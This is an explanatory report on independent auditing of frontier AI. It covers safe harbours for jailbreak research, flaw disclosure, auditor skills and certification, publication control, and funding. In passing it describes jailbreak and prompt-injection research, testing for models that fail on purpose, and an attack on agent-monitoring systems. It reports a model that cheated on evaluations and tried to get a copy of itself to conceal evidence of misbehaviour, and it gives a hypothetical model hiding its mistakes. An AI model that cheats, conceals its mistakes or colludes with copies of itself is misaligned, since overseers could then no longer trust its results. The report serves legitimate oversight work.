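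A company can also obstruct research without suspending anyone. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited how well its new model could help with AI research. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within two days, but according to The Next Web (2026) it kept them in place. A hidden limit can be worse for a researcher than a ban, because the researcher may unknowingly publish results from a model the company had weakened.

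### The risk of a lawsuit

Two US laws create most of the legal risk. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who enters a computer system without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to access information do not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. The ruling probably helps a researcher who types prompts into their own account, but it does not settle whether a jailbreak counts as going beyond authorised access.

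Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear whether a chatbot's safeguards count as such measures. In response to a petition, the US Copyright Office considered an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, but recommended against it in 2024. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

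A company can hinder uninvited research without going to court, as Facebook did in 2021. New York University's Ad Observatory had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, arguing that they had collected data without permission and put users' privacy at risk. The researchers also lost access to Facebook's tools for studying advertisements.

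An AI company could cut off researchers just as easily. Longpre and colleagues point out that it may have even more control than a social network, because people usually need an account to use a leading model and the model's answers are not public. But Facebook's privacy argument would be much weaker for an AI company, since a researcher who questions a chatbot from their own account doesn't collect anyone else's messages.

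After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged in February 2024 that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. OpenAI made this argument in its defence and did not sue anyone for testing the model. No AI developer appears to have sued an academic for testing a model, so the legal risk is probably small, but a university's lawyers may still advise against a study because of it.

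Criminal charges are less likely still. In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A study of whether a chatbot is biased, for instance, may not count as security research. In some places it is also a crime to generate certain images, whatever the purpose.

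### Two promises

In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent evaluation. The accompanying paper by Longpre and colleagues proposes a safe harbour of two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

Under the **legal promise**, the company would not sue researchers who follow its published rules. It would treat their testing as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the work. In return, researchers would avoid causing harm, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith.

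This promise would bind only the company, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to write a safe harbour for AI research into the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

The **technical promise** protects accounts, since a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose access. Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to keep it:

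- **Review before the research:** a university or another trusted body approves researchers and gives them access through its own account keys. The company can trace each key to the institution, which is responsible for any misuse.
- **Review after a suspension:** researchers register their plans in advance. If the company's systems flag an account, staff compare its activity with the registered plan. The company can still suspend the account, but it has to give a reason, and the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

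The first approach has a precedent at the University of Michigan, which controls access to data from Meta's 2020 election study. Its main weakness is that a company could choose only a few institutions, or leave out its critics. An auditor could also review applications, but it might turn away awkward applicants to keep the developer's business.

### From discovery to repair

Even with protection, researchers need to know whom to tell about a flaw. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said security testers have clear rules for this, but Carlini's own process for AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online. If other companies build products on the flawed model, it isn't clear whether researchers should tell only the developer or those companies too (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024)).

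*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 experts in fields such as machine learning, law and security, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, a disclosure programme at each developer, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute writes that, according to the paper, many researchers now report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

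Suppose a linguist suspects that a chatbot's safeguards work poorly in Zulu. Under this system, the flaw might be handled as follows:

1. The linguist reads the developer's disclosure policy, which permits the test, and writes 50 requests for help with scams. The chatbot answers 2 of them in English and 31 in Zulu.
2. The linguist fills in the standard form, giving the model version, the dates, the exact prompts, the success rate and the people the flaw could harm.
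3. The coordination centre checks the report and sends it to the developer. It also alerts two rival developers and a bank that uses the model in its customer service.
4. The developer and one rival reproduce the problem. They agree on a publication date 90 days away and start retraining their models.
5. The linguist tests the repaired chatbot with 50 new requests in Zulu, and it answers 3.
6. The linguist publishes the findings, and the centre adds the flaw to a public list so that other developers can check for it.

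Without a centre, the linguist would have to contact each company separately, as Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to do when a flaw affects several services. The fifth step would be difficult in any system. A programmer can often remove a software bug completely, but this chatbot still fails 6% of the time, so the linguist and the developer would need to agree in advance on what counts as a repair.

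### What companies offer now

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections, and waives conflicting terms "on a limited basis". This is close to the legal promise that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the statement includes no appeals process for suspended accounts. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) notes that it covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing.

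Under its security programme, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for flaws in its computer systems, provided that they acted in good faith "in our sole determination". The programme's May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers. Anthropic invites researchers to report these by email, although its usage policy forbids people to attempt jailbreaks without permission.

Anthropic grants permission through a separate scheme, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The scheme pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that works on many different questions, in this case about biological threats. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a model for testing. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. These terms may suit a professional hacker, but an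 academic could spend months on the work and have nothing to publish.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme that pays for certain safety flaws, such as hidden text that tricks an AI agent into leaking a user's data, if it works at least half the time. The announcement does not mention legal protection, and the programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI accepts those in private programmes, including one on biology whose top reward it has doubled to $50,000.

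These programmes protect or reward research on the few dangers that most worry the companies. They offer much less to someone who studies political bias or bad medical advice. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive topics.

### Would it protect attackers?

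Longpre and colleagues argue that protection under a safe harbour would depend on what people do, in reply to the concern that anyone caught jailbreaking a model could claim to be a researcher. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to run a scam would have broken the rules and lost the protection. Longpre and colleagues also argue that the present rules put honest researchers at a disadvantage, because attackers ignore them while researchers hesitate to study the flaws that attackers use.

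Software companies once threatened many of the people who reported security flaws in their products, but many companies now pay for such reports. The Justice Department also changed its policy on prosecuting security researchers after they had advocated for years.

The comparison with software bugs is imperfect. Once a company has repaired a bug and its customers have updated, the details are mostly harmless, but if a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, the explanation stays dangerous even after the company has fixed the model. The technical promise is also riskier than the legal one, because a thief who stole a university's account key could use it to ask dangerous questions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller response to objections and more evidence about the trade-offs.

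The legal promise seems worth making for almost all research, since a company gives up little by making it and can still sue anyone who breaks the rules. Protection from suspension also seems reasonable for research on subjects such as bias, manipulation and medical advice. Companies have good reason to vet people first when the subject is biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic already lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

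### What uninvited testing cannot reach

Even with both promises, researchers could test only what the public can use. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards also have to cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was internal, so no outsider could have tested it beforehand through a public account.

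Uninvited researchers also cannot see a company's internal records. The linguist could prove that the safeguards failed in Zulu, but could not find out whether the company's staff knew about the problem before they released the model.

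## What skills must an audit team have, and who should certify them?

Hardly anyone has all the skills that an audit of a frontier model requires, so auditors work in teams. For example, a linguist who finds a flaw in a model may never have interviewed a company's staff or compared their answers with its records, which an auditor has to do to find out what the staff knew about the flaw. There is still no accepted way to tell which teams are competent.

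### The skills and where people learn them

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. Brundage and colleagues say that teams auditing frontier models need, at minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with extra specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

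The table divides this expertise by task. Its last column is a rough judgement, because no survey appears to have measured where frontier auditors learned their skills.

| Expertise | Main task in an audit | Where people mainly learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Getting the model's best performance | AI companies and specialist auditors |
| Statistics and measurement | Deciding what a score means | Universities |
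| Interpretability | Looking inside the model for things it does not write down | AI companies, and universities that use open models |
| Computer security | Attacking the safeguards and protecting the company's secrets | Security firms, AI companies and governments |
| Subject knowledge | Writing realistic tasks and recognising a dangerous answer | Universities and the profession concerned |
| Social science | Studying how the model affects the people who use it | Universities |
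| Law | Interpreting the rules and the audit contract | Universities and law firms |
| Audit craft | Interviewing staff, tracing claims to records and documenting evidence | Accounting firms and regulators |

Universities are weakest in engineering. Getting a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, takes practice with the largest models and the software around them, and few academics get much of that practice. Outsiders have an even harder time learning how a developer's internal systems fit together. METR's researcher found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring while working on the company's infrastructure.

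Academics are much better suited to measurement. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test meant to show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A reviewer has to decide whether the test shows that or only measures general knowledge of microbiology. Psychologists and education researchers face the same problem when they design exams.

Academics already have some of the skills auditors need. The Forum lists mistakes to look for when reviewing a company's safety argument, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none, or leaving out unfavourable results. Academics who referee papers have seen both. But few academics have interviewed an employee who is worried about saying too much, or checked whether a risk assessment was written after the decision it was supposed to inform.

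People who combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity are rare, according to the Forum. Groves and colleagues therefore favour teams of specialists over generalists. They warn that the specialists must also understand one another, since a lawyer who knows what discrimination means in court may have to help an engineer turn that meaning into a calculation. Kalkar and colleagues would add people who know the place where the model will be used. A team testing accessibility, for example, would include disabled people as well as experts on disability.

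### A team for one question

Suppose a developer claims that its unreleased model gives beginners no significant help in shutting down a town's water supply. An auditor might assemble the following team:

- **A lead auditor** agrees with the developer on what "significant help" means, interviews the staff behind the claim, and takes responsibility for the report.
- **Two machine-learning engineers** connect the model to hacking tools and retrain a copy so that it stops refusing.
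- **A security specialist** tries to get past the safeguards on the version the public will use.
- **A water engineer** builds a simulated treatment plant and decides which actions would cause real damage.
- **An experimental psychologist** recruits 200 beginners and randomly gives half of them the retrained model and the other half only a search engine.
- **A statistician** writes the analysis plan before the experiment starts.
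- **An interpretability researcher** checks whether the model recognises the simulation as a test.
- **A lawyer**, working part-time, checks the participants' consent forms and the rules on hacking tools.

In the experiment, 9 of the 100 people with the model shut down the simulated plant, compared with 3 of the 100 without it. The lead auditor is ready to report that the claim is false. The statistician points out that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap only about three times in a thousand.

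Before anyone recruits more people, the water engineer reads the nine successful attempts. Four of them relied on a valve that any real plant would protect with a manual lock. The team corrects the simulation and then runs the larger experiment. Without the statistician, the auditor would have reported a weak result as a firm one, and without the water engineer, the larger experiment would have repeated the flaw in the simulation.

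The water engineer, the psychologist and the statistician could come from universities. The nine-person team is larger than the six-member teams that METR and Apollo have placed inside developers, but several members would work for only a few weeks.

### What surveys have found

The best-known survey of AI auditors, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), is now more than four years old. It identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms or in closely related work. Of the 152 people who answered its questionnaire, only 56 had taken part in an audit. Their experience was in areas such as hiring, insurance, credit and social media.

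These auditors shared few methods. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools, and most had built their own. More than three-quarters checked a system's accuracy or fairness, but fewer than 40% tested whether it could withstand deliberate attack, a test now routine in frontier evaluations. Many also had little influence. About 80% had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make.

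Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but formal accreditation of auditors was among the three least popular of 13 proposals, and 75 people ranked it last. The paper acknowledges that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups. It still recommends a formal system for evaluating auditors, partly because many respondents doubted the rigour of their peers.

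The results are useful as history, but they describe a different workforce. Most respondents were in the United States or Europe, and the survey took place before ChatGPT came out. More recent surveys have covered other topics. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), for example, reports a survey on what an audit of a model's robustness should include, not who is qualified to carry one out. Researchers invited 1,720 people and received 143 replies (8%).

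BCS, the British professional body for computing, puts the UK market for AI assurance at £1.01 billion in 2024. "Assurance" covers every kind of checking that makes AI more trustworthy, so the figure does not show how many people could audit a frontier model.

### How to recognise a competent auditor

The simplest method is to certify individual auditors. Groves and colleagues report that organisations such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors, and *Can You Even Audit an AI?* (2026), a session for working auditors, covered another certificate, Advanced in AI Audit. Certificates are fairly cheap, and auditors keep them when they change jobs. But clients may not know which ones require real ability. Experienced auditors also have little reason to get one, so a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner.

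Accreditation applies to organisations, and involves an official body checking that a firm is competent, impartial and consistent. In the United Kingdom, that body would be the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that accreditation would have to rest on technical standards, which are still few and narrow.

UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. But a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

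Peer reviewers examine the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body inspect a sample of audits and accept each one, order corrections or declare it deficient. Peer review probably provides the best evidence of quality, but it is expensive, and the developer has to open its systems to more people. The field is also so small that a reviewer may be the auditor's friend or rival.

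Clients can also judge auditors by their track record. When *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked respondents to name the best auditors, everyone who received more than one mention had published at least one audit. Judging auditors by published work favours academics, because publishing is part of their job. Track records are less useful for private audits, because confidentiality can hide both good and bad work. An auditor who has never found a serious problem may have examined only safe models or missed the problems.

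### Certify now, or wait?

One reason to certify auditors early is that the Illinois law will start to require audits by people with demonstrated competence in January 2028. If no independent body has defined competence by then, each developer will in effect define it when it chooses an auditor. An official list of qualified evaluators would also help the EU check a developer's claim that it skipped outside evaluation because it found nobody qualified.

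Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that starts with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as alignment or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let newcomers learn. The programme would also train academics, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary technical skills and might welcome the income.

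Under this plan, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would make the final decision about who is competent. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Governments would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To keep it independent, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

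The case for waiting to certify auditors is that nobody can certify skill in methods that do not yet work reliably. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an auditor can apply a method correctly even when it cannot support the conclusion. For example, two certified auditors might run the same hacking test correctly and both reach the wrong conclusion, because the test cannot detect a model that is failing on purpose.

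Audit methods also change quickly. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. An auditor who had passed an exam on chatbots would have had to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, suggests that the field is immature. More than half of the documents it examined did not specify who the auditor should be, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In US aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a recognised quality standard. But about two-thirds of the audits in the review were only concepts or proposals, so the results reflect what researchers write more than what working auditors do.

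If certification is delayed, the developer will usually decide who is competent to audit, because it controls access. Researchers can criticise the choice afterwards, but only if the auditor publishes enough for them to judge. This is a serious weakness in the case for waiting, though early certification could give a different group too much power. When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify auditors, many interviewees suggested their own organisation.

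According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK government considered certifying people, certifying audit processes and accrediting firms, and decided to start with people. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes the government's view that the market was too young to develop "generalisable requirements to certify organisations".

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, therefore begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. According to the trade association techUK, a consortium chaired by BCS took on this work in June 2026 and has a year to complete it. Professional certification would follow, and techUK's *One year on* indicates that it would start with AI auditing.

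Certifying people may be no easier than certifying firms, since both use the same immature methods. But it seems sensible to start by certifying skills that should outlast any particular method, such as handling evidence, protecting secrets and recognising when a result does not support a conclusion. Certificates for testing methods could each cover one kind of work and expire after about two years, which is how often holders of a well-known privacy certificate have to renew it.

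A practical exam would be more convincing than a written one. For example, the certifying body could plant ten faults in an open model, such as a hidden trigger or a concealed ability, and give each candidate a week to find them. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would not guarantee success in a real audit. Kalkar and colleagues suggest also adding test cases to evaluators' routine work without telling them, to see whether they are as careful when they don't know anyone is checking.

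### Pay and movement between jobs

Auditors compete for engineers with the companies they audit. If a developer pays an experienced engineer $600,000 a year, an auditor that matched this would spend $150,000 on three months of one engineer's time. That is between a quarter and a half of what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire basic audit would cost.

Governments have an even harder time hiring qualified staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine high-risk industries and concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. They roughly estimate that this could require hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Brundage and colleagues want the organization that audits the auditors to be a nonprofit, partly so that it can pay more than a government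 agency.

Auditors can reduce the problem by hiring fewer generalists. Stein and colleagues advise them to concentrate on one or two kinds of audit and to develop their tests on open models. Offering academics part-time work would also help, because an auditor can give a professor access to unreleased models without matching a full-time company salary. This would help less with recruiting engineers, who are the hardest to find in universities.

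Former employees of AI companies have the engineering experience that auditors lack, but they may have to judge their own work or that of old colleagues. They may also share the company's assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers have such similar social circles and ideas about risk that the field could become a "monoculture". Auditors who hope a developer will soon hire them also have a reason to be lenient.

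Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor with no such ties. For example, someone who left a developer three months ago could explain how to read its monitoring logs, while another person judged whether the monitoring was adequate. This separation would work only if the lead auditor had enough technical knowledge to disagree with the former employee.

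### AI agents as audit staff

AI agents can do some of the work that auditors cannot find people to do. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents read far more than three people could have, but also made mistakes. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of labour more systematically by asking 71 people to look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

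With the agents' help, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Their suggestions introduced participants to new kinds of attack but sometimes narrowed what people tried next. Participants often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with little change, and a person who rarely changes an agent's work is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

Agents therefore seem safer for suggesting attacks than for judging the results, because a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes while a bad judgement can end up in the report. An auditor who uses them for both could take four precautions:

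1. Before the audit, run the agent on transcripts that experts have already judged, and count its misses and false alarms.
2. Have people judge some of the new transcripts before they see the agent's verdict.
3. Have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the agent did not flag.
4. Record the agent's instructions and model version so that someone else can repeat the work.

The four industry practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted similar records. They needed to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a successful attack after fixing the problem. They also thought the auditing agents themselves needed evaluation and maintenance.

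Reading the unflagged transcripts can take a lot of time. Suppose an agent flags 50 of 5,000 transcripts, and people read 300 of the remaining 4,950 without finding a problem. They can be 95% confident that the agent missed fewer than about 50, so it could still have missed nearly as many as it found. To be equally confident that it missed fewer than five, they would have to read about 2,200.

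## Who should pay auditors and decide what they publish?

Even a skilled audit team can produce a misleading report if the company it examines can edit the text or hire a more agreeable auditor next year. Developers and auditors argued in October 2026 about companies editing reports. They have said less in public about who pays auditors, which may matter as much.

### The October negotiations

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people who described the talks to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position toward some evaluators. A week later it announced the terms that let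 METR's embedded team publish without Anthropic's approval.

The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would do little harm if it applied to individuals and not to whole organisations. Having employees watch could keep serious problems hidden, because an engineer who knows about a skipped safety test is unlikely to mention it in front of a colleague.

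Anthropic replied that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and had decided what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Neither reply flatly contradicts the story, because Anthropic's does not rule out that some discussions fit the description, and OpenAI's does not rule out approving parts of a report.

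Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies impose similar terms on most firms they work with, so the clause alone does not suggest bad intent. But if "confidential" covers everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can veto nearly the whole report.

More than 200 researchers had signed the September letter on evaluators' independence by the time of the Reuters story. They asked for control over findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation, but the letter is not binding.

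Retaliation became a more pressing subject on 9 October, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

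An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Either way, the dismissals could make employees more cautious about talking to auditors, who depend on those conversations. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### Approving a report and redacting it

METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how much power a developer can have under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding with them that they would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But it warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private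 information.

That right covered a lot in this case. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 if it discarded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

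METR therefore based its conclusion, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It also reported, from incidents OpenAI had disclosed, that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. To its credit, OpenAI let METR publish both the reassuring conclusion and the embarrassing incident, but nobody knows what it would have done with a conclusion that threatened the launch. An informal understanding is weakest when the two sides have fallen out. METR itself wrote that the public should not treat the review as robust formal oversight.

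METR later got terms at Anthropic that let the company remove certain kinds of facts but not veto conclusions. Suppose an auditor finds that a model hid its mistakes in 30 of 1,000 internal tasks, and that it started doing so after the developer changed one of its training rewards. A contract like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol would let the developer block publication of all of this. If the contract protected only training methods, the developer could delete the description of the reward, but the auditor could still publish the 3% figure, state that a change in training was the probable cause, and say that the developer had removed the supporting details.

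Some findings are both facts and conclusions. For example, "A change in training taught the model to hide its mistakes" is a fact about training and a conclusion about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Letting someone other than the developer read the full report would help. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending it to the body that oversees auditors, and to a regulator or court if the company has to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. A panel of other auditors would examine disputed findings, and anything it could not resolve would stay visible in the record.

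A company can also respond to criticism by changing the criticised document. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published its review of the original version alongside an updated review, explained the differences, and told readers to rely on the first review. Other auditors could easily take the same precaution.

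### What auditors hold back themselves

A contract can't prevent an auditor from softening its criticism to stay on good terms with a company. METR sent the companies in its Frontier Risk Report a draft one week before publication, for notice rather than approval. But it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its decisions. For instance, it set a relatively high bar for challenging a redaction.

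The investigators of the Hugging Face attack changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings. Emphasis and tone still matter, because many readers of a 91-page report will read only the summary.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic's tier system may add to the pressure by giving evaluators a reason to please the company in their first report. SecureBio needs approval to publish its current review, and NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

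Some evidence suggests that auditors still publish bad news. METR's *Updates* lists a report from 22 October on a three-week attack on OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. During the attack, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. But a list of published reports can't show what auditors left out of them, or which reports never appeared.

### Who pays now

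The obvious way to fund an audit is to charge the company being audited, since the company benefits and taxpayers owe nothing. The usual warning against this comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, which then collapsed in value.

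Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites research that found a milder form of the same problem in financial auditing. Incentives such as dependence on one client, or the hope of a job there, systematically bias auditors' findings in management's favour, even without fraud.

Auditors can avoid this problem by relying on donations, as METR does. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has also written that it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations.

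Even with this policy, METR announced in August 2026 that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. But few other auditors could raise as much, and donors have their own interests. METR's donors are paying for work on the loss of control over AI, and an auditor who wanted to study bad medical advice might find much less support. Donors can also stop giving at any time.

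Free computing credits are a less visible form of company support. METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. The Hugging Face team used roughly $400,000 in OpenAI credits, which equals about 0.6% of METR's new commitments. METR could have paid such a bill itself, but it could not have bought access to an unreleased model. A well-funded auditor that refused credits would therefore look less dependent on developers but would still rely on them for access. A poorly funded auditor may be unable to do the work without the credits.

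Governments can fund work that interests no donor, but Kalkar and colleagues note that government bodies face political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may also prefer a lenient auditor.

### A levy that someone else spends

Kalkar and colleagues propose to keep company money and take away the company's choice of auditor. The law would require developers to pay into a common fund, and an administrator that neither companies nor auditors govern would spend it. An audit would go through these stages:

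1. The administrator charges each company an annual fee in advance. The fee rises with the size of the company and the complexity of its models.
2. Approved auditors bid for an audit by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee first rejects bids that lack the expertise or security, and only then compares prices. If several bidders qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
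4. The company can object to the chosen auditor by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications. It cannot pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the auditor has collected the data and again when it delivers the final report. The amount does not depend on the result, so an auditor gains nothing by finding more faults either.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto its use. Another part of the fund would pay for training, shared methods and grants to newcomers. A university group would probably find this part the easiest place to start.

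The fund need not be large. Suppose six developers each need one audit a year at $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second level of assurance. If a quarter of the fund's budget goes to costs other than audits, it needs $8 million a year. A developer with half of the group's revenue might pay $4 million, a small amount for a company that earns billions.

Several existing arrangements have parts of this design, though none has all of it.

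| Arrangement | Who pays | What separates the payer from the work | Weakness as a model for AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | The regulated firm | The regulator can appoint the reviewer | The firm appoints the reviewer in some cases |
| US drug approval | Drug companies, through fees since 1992 | A public agency judges the results | The companies supply the trials that the agency judges |
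| US oversight of financial auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | An independent nonprofit collects and spends the money | It pays for inspecting auditors, while companies still hire their own |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, with an initial $130 million over six years | A trust holds the money and the members' contracts | Meta decides whether to add more |
| International Accord on garment factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | The brands' fees go into collective funding | Brands join voluntarily |
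| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Separate committees evaluate the projects | Either funder could withdraw |

The British reviews are the most useful comparison. The firm always pays, even when the regulator picks the reviewer, so who pays seems to matter less than who chooses the reviewer.

The proposal needs legislation, and most of the bodies it describes do not exist yet. The administrator would have its own governance but would be part of the organisation that approves auditors, so an auditor that annoyed that organisation might lose both its approval and its work. Companies could also lobby to keep the fees low. Even with secure funding, an auditor would still need someone with the power to order an uncooperative developer to open its files. Some of the proposal's authors work for evaluation organisations, which could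 benefit from guaranteed income.

A developer could adopt part of the design without waiting for a law. It could put several years of audit fees into a trust and let the trustees choose the auditor. Meta accepted a similar arrangement for its Oversight Board, though that case also shows that a company keeps some influence if the trust needs refilling.

### Shares and large clients

Rules on conflicts of interest matter more while companies choose their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from the AEF-1 standard that people should not help evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. They would also bar auditors from charging the companies they assess for advice on fixing problems.

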